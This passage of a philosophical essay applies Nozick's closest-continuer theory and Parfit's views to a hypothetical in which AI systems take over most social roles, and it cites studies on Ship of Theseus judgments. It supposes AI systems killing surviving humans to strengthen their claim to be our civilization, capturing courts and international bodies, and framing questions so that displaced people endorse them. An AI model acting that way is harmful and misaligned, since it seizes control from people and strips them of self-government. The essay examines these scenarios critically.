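Suppose that a handover has transferred most roles to AI systems but left the human population alive. The surviving humans score 1 on membership, since they are the original members and their children, and 0.1 on roles, since they still fill a tenth of them. The AI-run system scores 0 on membership and 0.9 on roles. If membership has weight *w* and roles have the remaining weight, 1 − *w*, the overall scores are

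Humans: *w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) = 0.1 + 0.9*w*

AI-run system: 0.9(1 − *w*) = 0.9 − 0.9*w*

The scores are equal when 1.8*w* = 0.8, so *w* = 4/9, or about 0.44.

| Weight of membership | Humans | AI-run system | Closest continuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.72 | AI-run system |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.54 | AI-run system |
| 4/9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Humans |
| 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Humans |

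Two people could agree on every fact about this society and still disagree about which side continued our civilization if one gave membership a weight of 0.40 and the other 0.50. Nozick also considers requiring a continuer to beat its rivals by a clear margin. With a required margin of 0.2, neither side would be our civilization at any membership weight between about 0.33 and 0.56.

The result also depends on the scores. Giving the AI-run system 0 on membership assumes that AI systems are not members of our society. If they had become members to some extent and the system scored 0.5, the verdict would change at a weight of about 0.62.

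Nozick's theory does not specify how much weight each dimension of continuity should get. He calls it a schema and says the relevant dimensions depend on the kind of thing in question. The survey *recent work on identity* notes that he counts both psychological and physical continuity for persons. He thinks we may have to decide what matters most for a ship, but that people will not accept an arbitrary decision about whether somebody is *them*. Displaced humans would probably feel the same about their civilization.

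The weights can depend on why someone is asking. A record company that is owed an album cares who is bound by the contract, while a fan who grew up with the first album may care only about the voices on it. A state's foreign creditors would care about roles, because they need to know whether someone still runs the treasury. A woman wondering whether her grandchildren will have a country of their own is asking largely about membership. The creditors and the woman each have a good reason for their weights, but neither reason gives the other grounds to change theirs.

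A more general reason to weight membership heavily is that institutions exist largely for the people who live under them. Ordinary generational turnover doesn't support a low weight, because any sensible scoring would count members' children in full.

### Whether eliminating a rival would help

Suppose that membership has a weight of 0.6, so the humans score 0.64 and the AI-run system 0.36, and that any score above 0.3 is close enough. The humans are then our civilization's closest continuer. If the AI systems killed all the humans, the AI-run system would still score 0.36 but would become the closest continuer, so the killing would strengthen its claim to be our civilization. If membership instead has a weight of 0.3, the humans score 0.37 and the AI-run system 0.63. The humans then face a similar temptation, because they could become the closest continuer by shutting the system down.

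This happens because being the closest continuer is not an intrinsic property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a property is intrinsic, roughly, if a thing could have it whether or not anything else existed. Being round is intrinsic, but being lonely, in David Lewis's sense, is not, because it requires that nothing else exist. Being the closest continuer is a little like this, since it requires that nothing closer exist. Many philosophers find it hard to believe that a thing's identity could depend on the absence of something else.

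The English philosopher Bernard Williams adopted a stricter rule, under which whether someone is the original person cannot depend on whether a rival exists. Suppose that a person enters a machine and an exact match steps out of another machine to the left, without crossing the space between. A second match could have stepped out on the right, and then neither would have been the original person. Williams concluded that the one on the left is not the original even when nobody appears on the right. But his argument concerns people who emerge after a gap, so it does not rule out successors that take over gradually.

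Nozick accepts the dependence instead. His Vienna Circle example is meant to show that we already judge this way, since most people agree that the group in Istanbul is the Circle if the other members are dead and an offshoot if they are not. Slors (2004) defends the theory as externalist in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, and argues that it addresses a problem about personal identity that no internalist theory can solve.

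Nozick partly answers the worry about elimination. He imagines that surgeons move half of an ill person's brain into a new body, along with the person's whole psychology, while the old body stays alive with the other half. If the old body dies within a minute, he thinks the person can still have survived in the new one. If it lives for another three years, he thinks it was the person all along, and the duplicate does not become that person when the old body dies. So an AI-run system that had existed beside a human society for a century could not become our civilization by then killing the humans.

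This creates two difficulties for a gradualist. First, if a long overlap harms a successor's claim to be our civilization but a short one does not, the successor could protect its claim by eliminating us early. Second, gradualists usually cite a long overlap as evidence of continuity, but it is good evidence only if humans and AI systems spend that time as members of one society. If they form two separate societies, a longer overlap strengthens the humans' claim.

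Nozick also comes close to this worry when he imagines a teletransporter with a setting that builds the duplicate but leaves the original person alive. He supposes that somebody shoots the original during the transmission. It seems wrong to say that the victim has therefore travelled. But if the machine's own method of removing the original were expensive, travellers might choose the cheaper setting and arrange to die in some other way. Nozick leaves open whether they would have travelled.

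The theory is less alarming if we separate identity from entitlement. Many legal systems bar a murderer from inheriting from the victim, so a court can refuse the estate to a man who killed his father and brothers, even if he is the only surviving son. An AI-run system that had killed its rivals might likewise be our closest continuer without having any right to our property or our place in treaties. Withholding those rights removes some of the reward for killing, but only if someone is left to enforce the rule.

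### When a thing divides

Parfit goes further in his reply and asks whether identity is worth having. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines that surgeons successfully transplant each half of his brain into the body of a different brother. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. If only one operation had worked, Parfit would have survived as that person. But he cannot be both, since they are two people, and there is no reason he should be one rather than the other. He thinks the best description is that he is neither.

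Yet Parfit denies that this outcome is about as bad as death. His relation to each of the two people contains everything it would have contained if the other operation had failed, except identity, which is missing only because both operations succeeded. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness rather than identity. One person can have these relations with two people.

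If the same is true of civilizations, an AI-run system would gain nothing of importance by eliminating its human rivals. It might then count as our civilization, but it would have preserved no more of our knowledge, law and culture than before, and anything that only the humans had preserved would be lost. Parfit's view therefore removes the perverse incentive that Nozick's theory seems to create, at least for successors that care about what matters and not about counting as our civilization.

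It also changes the question for a gradualist, who would have less need to prove that an AI-run system was identical with our civilization than to show how much of value it had kept. In Parfit's operation, each person who wakes up inherits the original person's whole psychology, which is why dividing looks like succeeding twice. But in the handover, the humans remain the civilization's members, while the AI-run system takes over nearly all the roles. If much of what mattered was that people governed themselves, neither side has kept it, even though the people and the government both still exist.

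### What people judge

Rose and colleagues tested Hobbes's version on 2,722 people at 22 locations, in 18 languages. Participants read about John, who built a rowboat called Drifter and replaced every plank over 30 years. He kept the old planks and then assembled them into another boat from the same plans. Participants had to side with one of two friends who disagreed about which boat was Drifter. The researchers excluded 296 people who misunderstood the story. Of the remaining 2,426, 64% chose the repaired boat.

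The results varied widely from place to place. In Italy 82% chose the repaired boat, while participants in Mongolia split evenly. Among the Nasa, an Indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the boat with the original planks, though that sample had only 56 people. Participants on both sides were confident, with average certainty of about 79 out of 100. Rose and colleagues conclude that people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, and give them different weights.

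*How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) argues that these results don't show whether the story is a genuine puzzle, because people can disagree without any of them feeling torn. In five later experiments, each with roughly 100 to 135 British and American participants, people could also choose an answer that accepted both boats. Between 44% and 71% chose it, making it the most common answer.

The same experiments suggest that the weights depend on why the question is asked. When participants had to choose one boat, 66% chose the repaired one if the friends wanted Drifter for an outing, compared with 50% if they wanted it for a museum exhibition. The samples are small, but the difference is in the expected direction, since a museum has more reason to care about original wood.

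*Tracing the Identity of Objects* (2006), by the psychologists Lance Rips, Sergey Blok and George Newman, turned Nozick's theory into a quantitative model of how people judge identity. Rips describes the work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Straat Science*. In the model, people first ask whether a later object is a close enough causal outgrowth of the earlier one, and then whether it is closer than its competitors. A shredded magazine, for example, is a causal outgrowth of the original but probably isn't close enough to be the same magazine. In one experiment, participants read about an iceberg that had split into two pieces, whose sizes varied, and said which piece, if either, was the original. The model fitted their answers.

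The researchers then showed people Y-shaped maps of streets and rivers and asked which branch, if either, continued the trunk. Answers depended on how well the better branch lined up with the trunk and how far apart the two branches were. So people took the rival branch into account, as they should on Nozick's theory, even when the trunk had not caused either branch. Newman, Blok and Rips (2006), in *Beliefs in afterlife as a by-product of persistence judgments*, argue that people usually trace an object's identity through its causal history.

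These findings support Nozick's theory as an account of how people think, but they don't show that it is true. They also concern boats, icebergs and roads, not civilizations. Researchers could test judgments about a handover by describing the same AI-run society to all participants and telling only half of them that a human society had survived beside it. If fewer people in that half said the AI-run society was our civilization, the survivors' existence would be affecting the judgment. Researchers could also test whether participants who imagined themselves among the survivors gave membership more weight.

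### How people differ from planks

Unlike the planks in Hobbes's shed, which someone else has to assemble, displaced people can act for themselves. The founders of the Sugababes chose to reunite, performed under another name while they had to, and later got the old one back. Displaced humans could likewise found schools, go to court or try to recover their positions, and so raise their own score on roles. A low score at one moment may therefore be weak evidence of how the dispute will end.

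People can also persuade others to reject a rival's claim. After Yugoslavia broke up, the federation of Serbia and Montenegro claimed to be the same state and therefore entitled to Yugoslavia's seat at the United Nations. The other former republics objected, and in 1992 the UN decided that the federation could not automatically continue the old membership. The federation joined as a new member in 2000. Humans might have less success against an AI-run system, since AI systems could by then be staffing the courts and international bodies that would hear the case.

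Displaced humans might survive but be unable to object. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people could survive and prosper after permanently losing both their influence over civilization's course and any realistic way of restoring it. In a forum essay, KunYuan, who founded an AI company in Singapore, fears that people everywhere will end up like a judge who signs AI-drafted orders without really deciding them. The essay offers no measurements, but if it is right, displaced people might endorse the AI system's claim because the system had framed the question for them.

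Finally, displaced people can be wronged, unlike the planks removed from Theseus's ship. An AI-run system that called itself humanity might sell land, spend pension funds and sign treaties on behalf of people it had never consulted. Those people would have a complaint against it even if it were their civilization's closest continuer under Nozick's theory.
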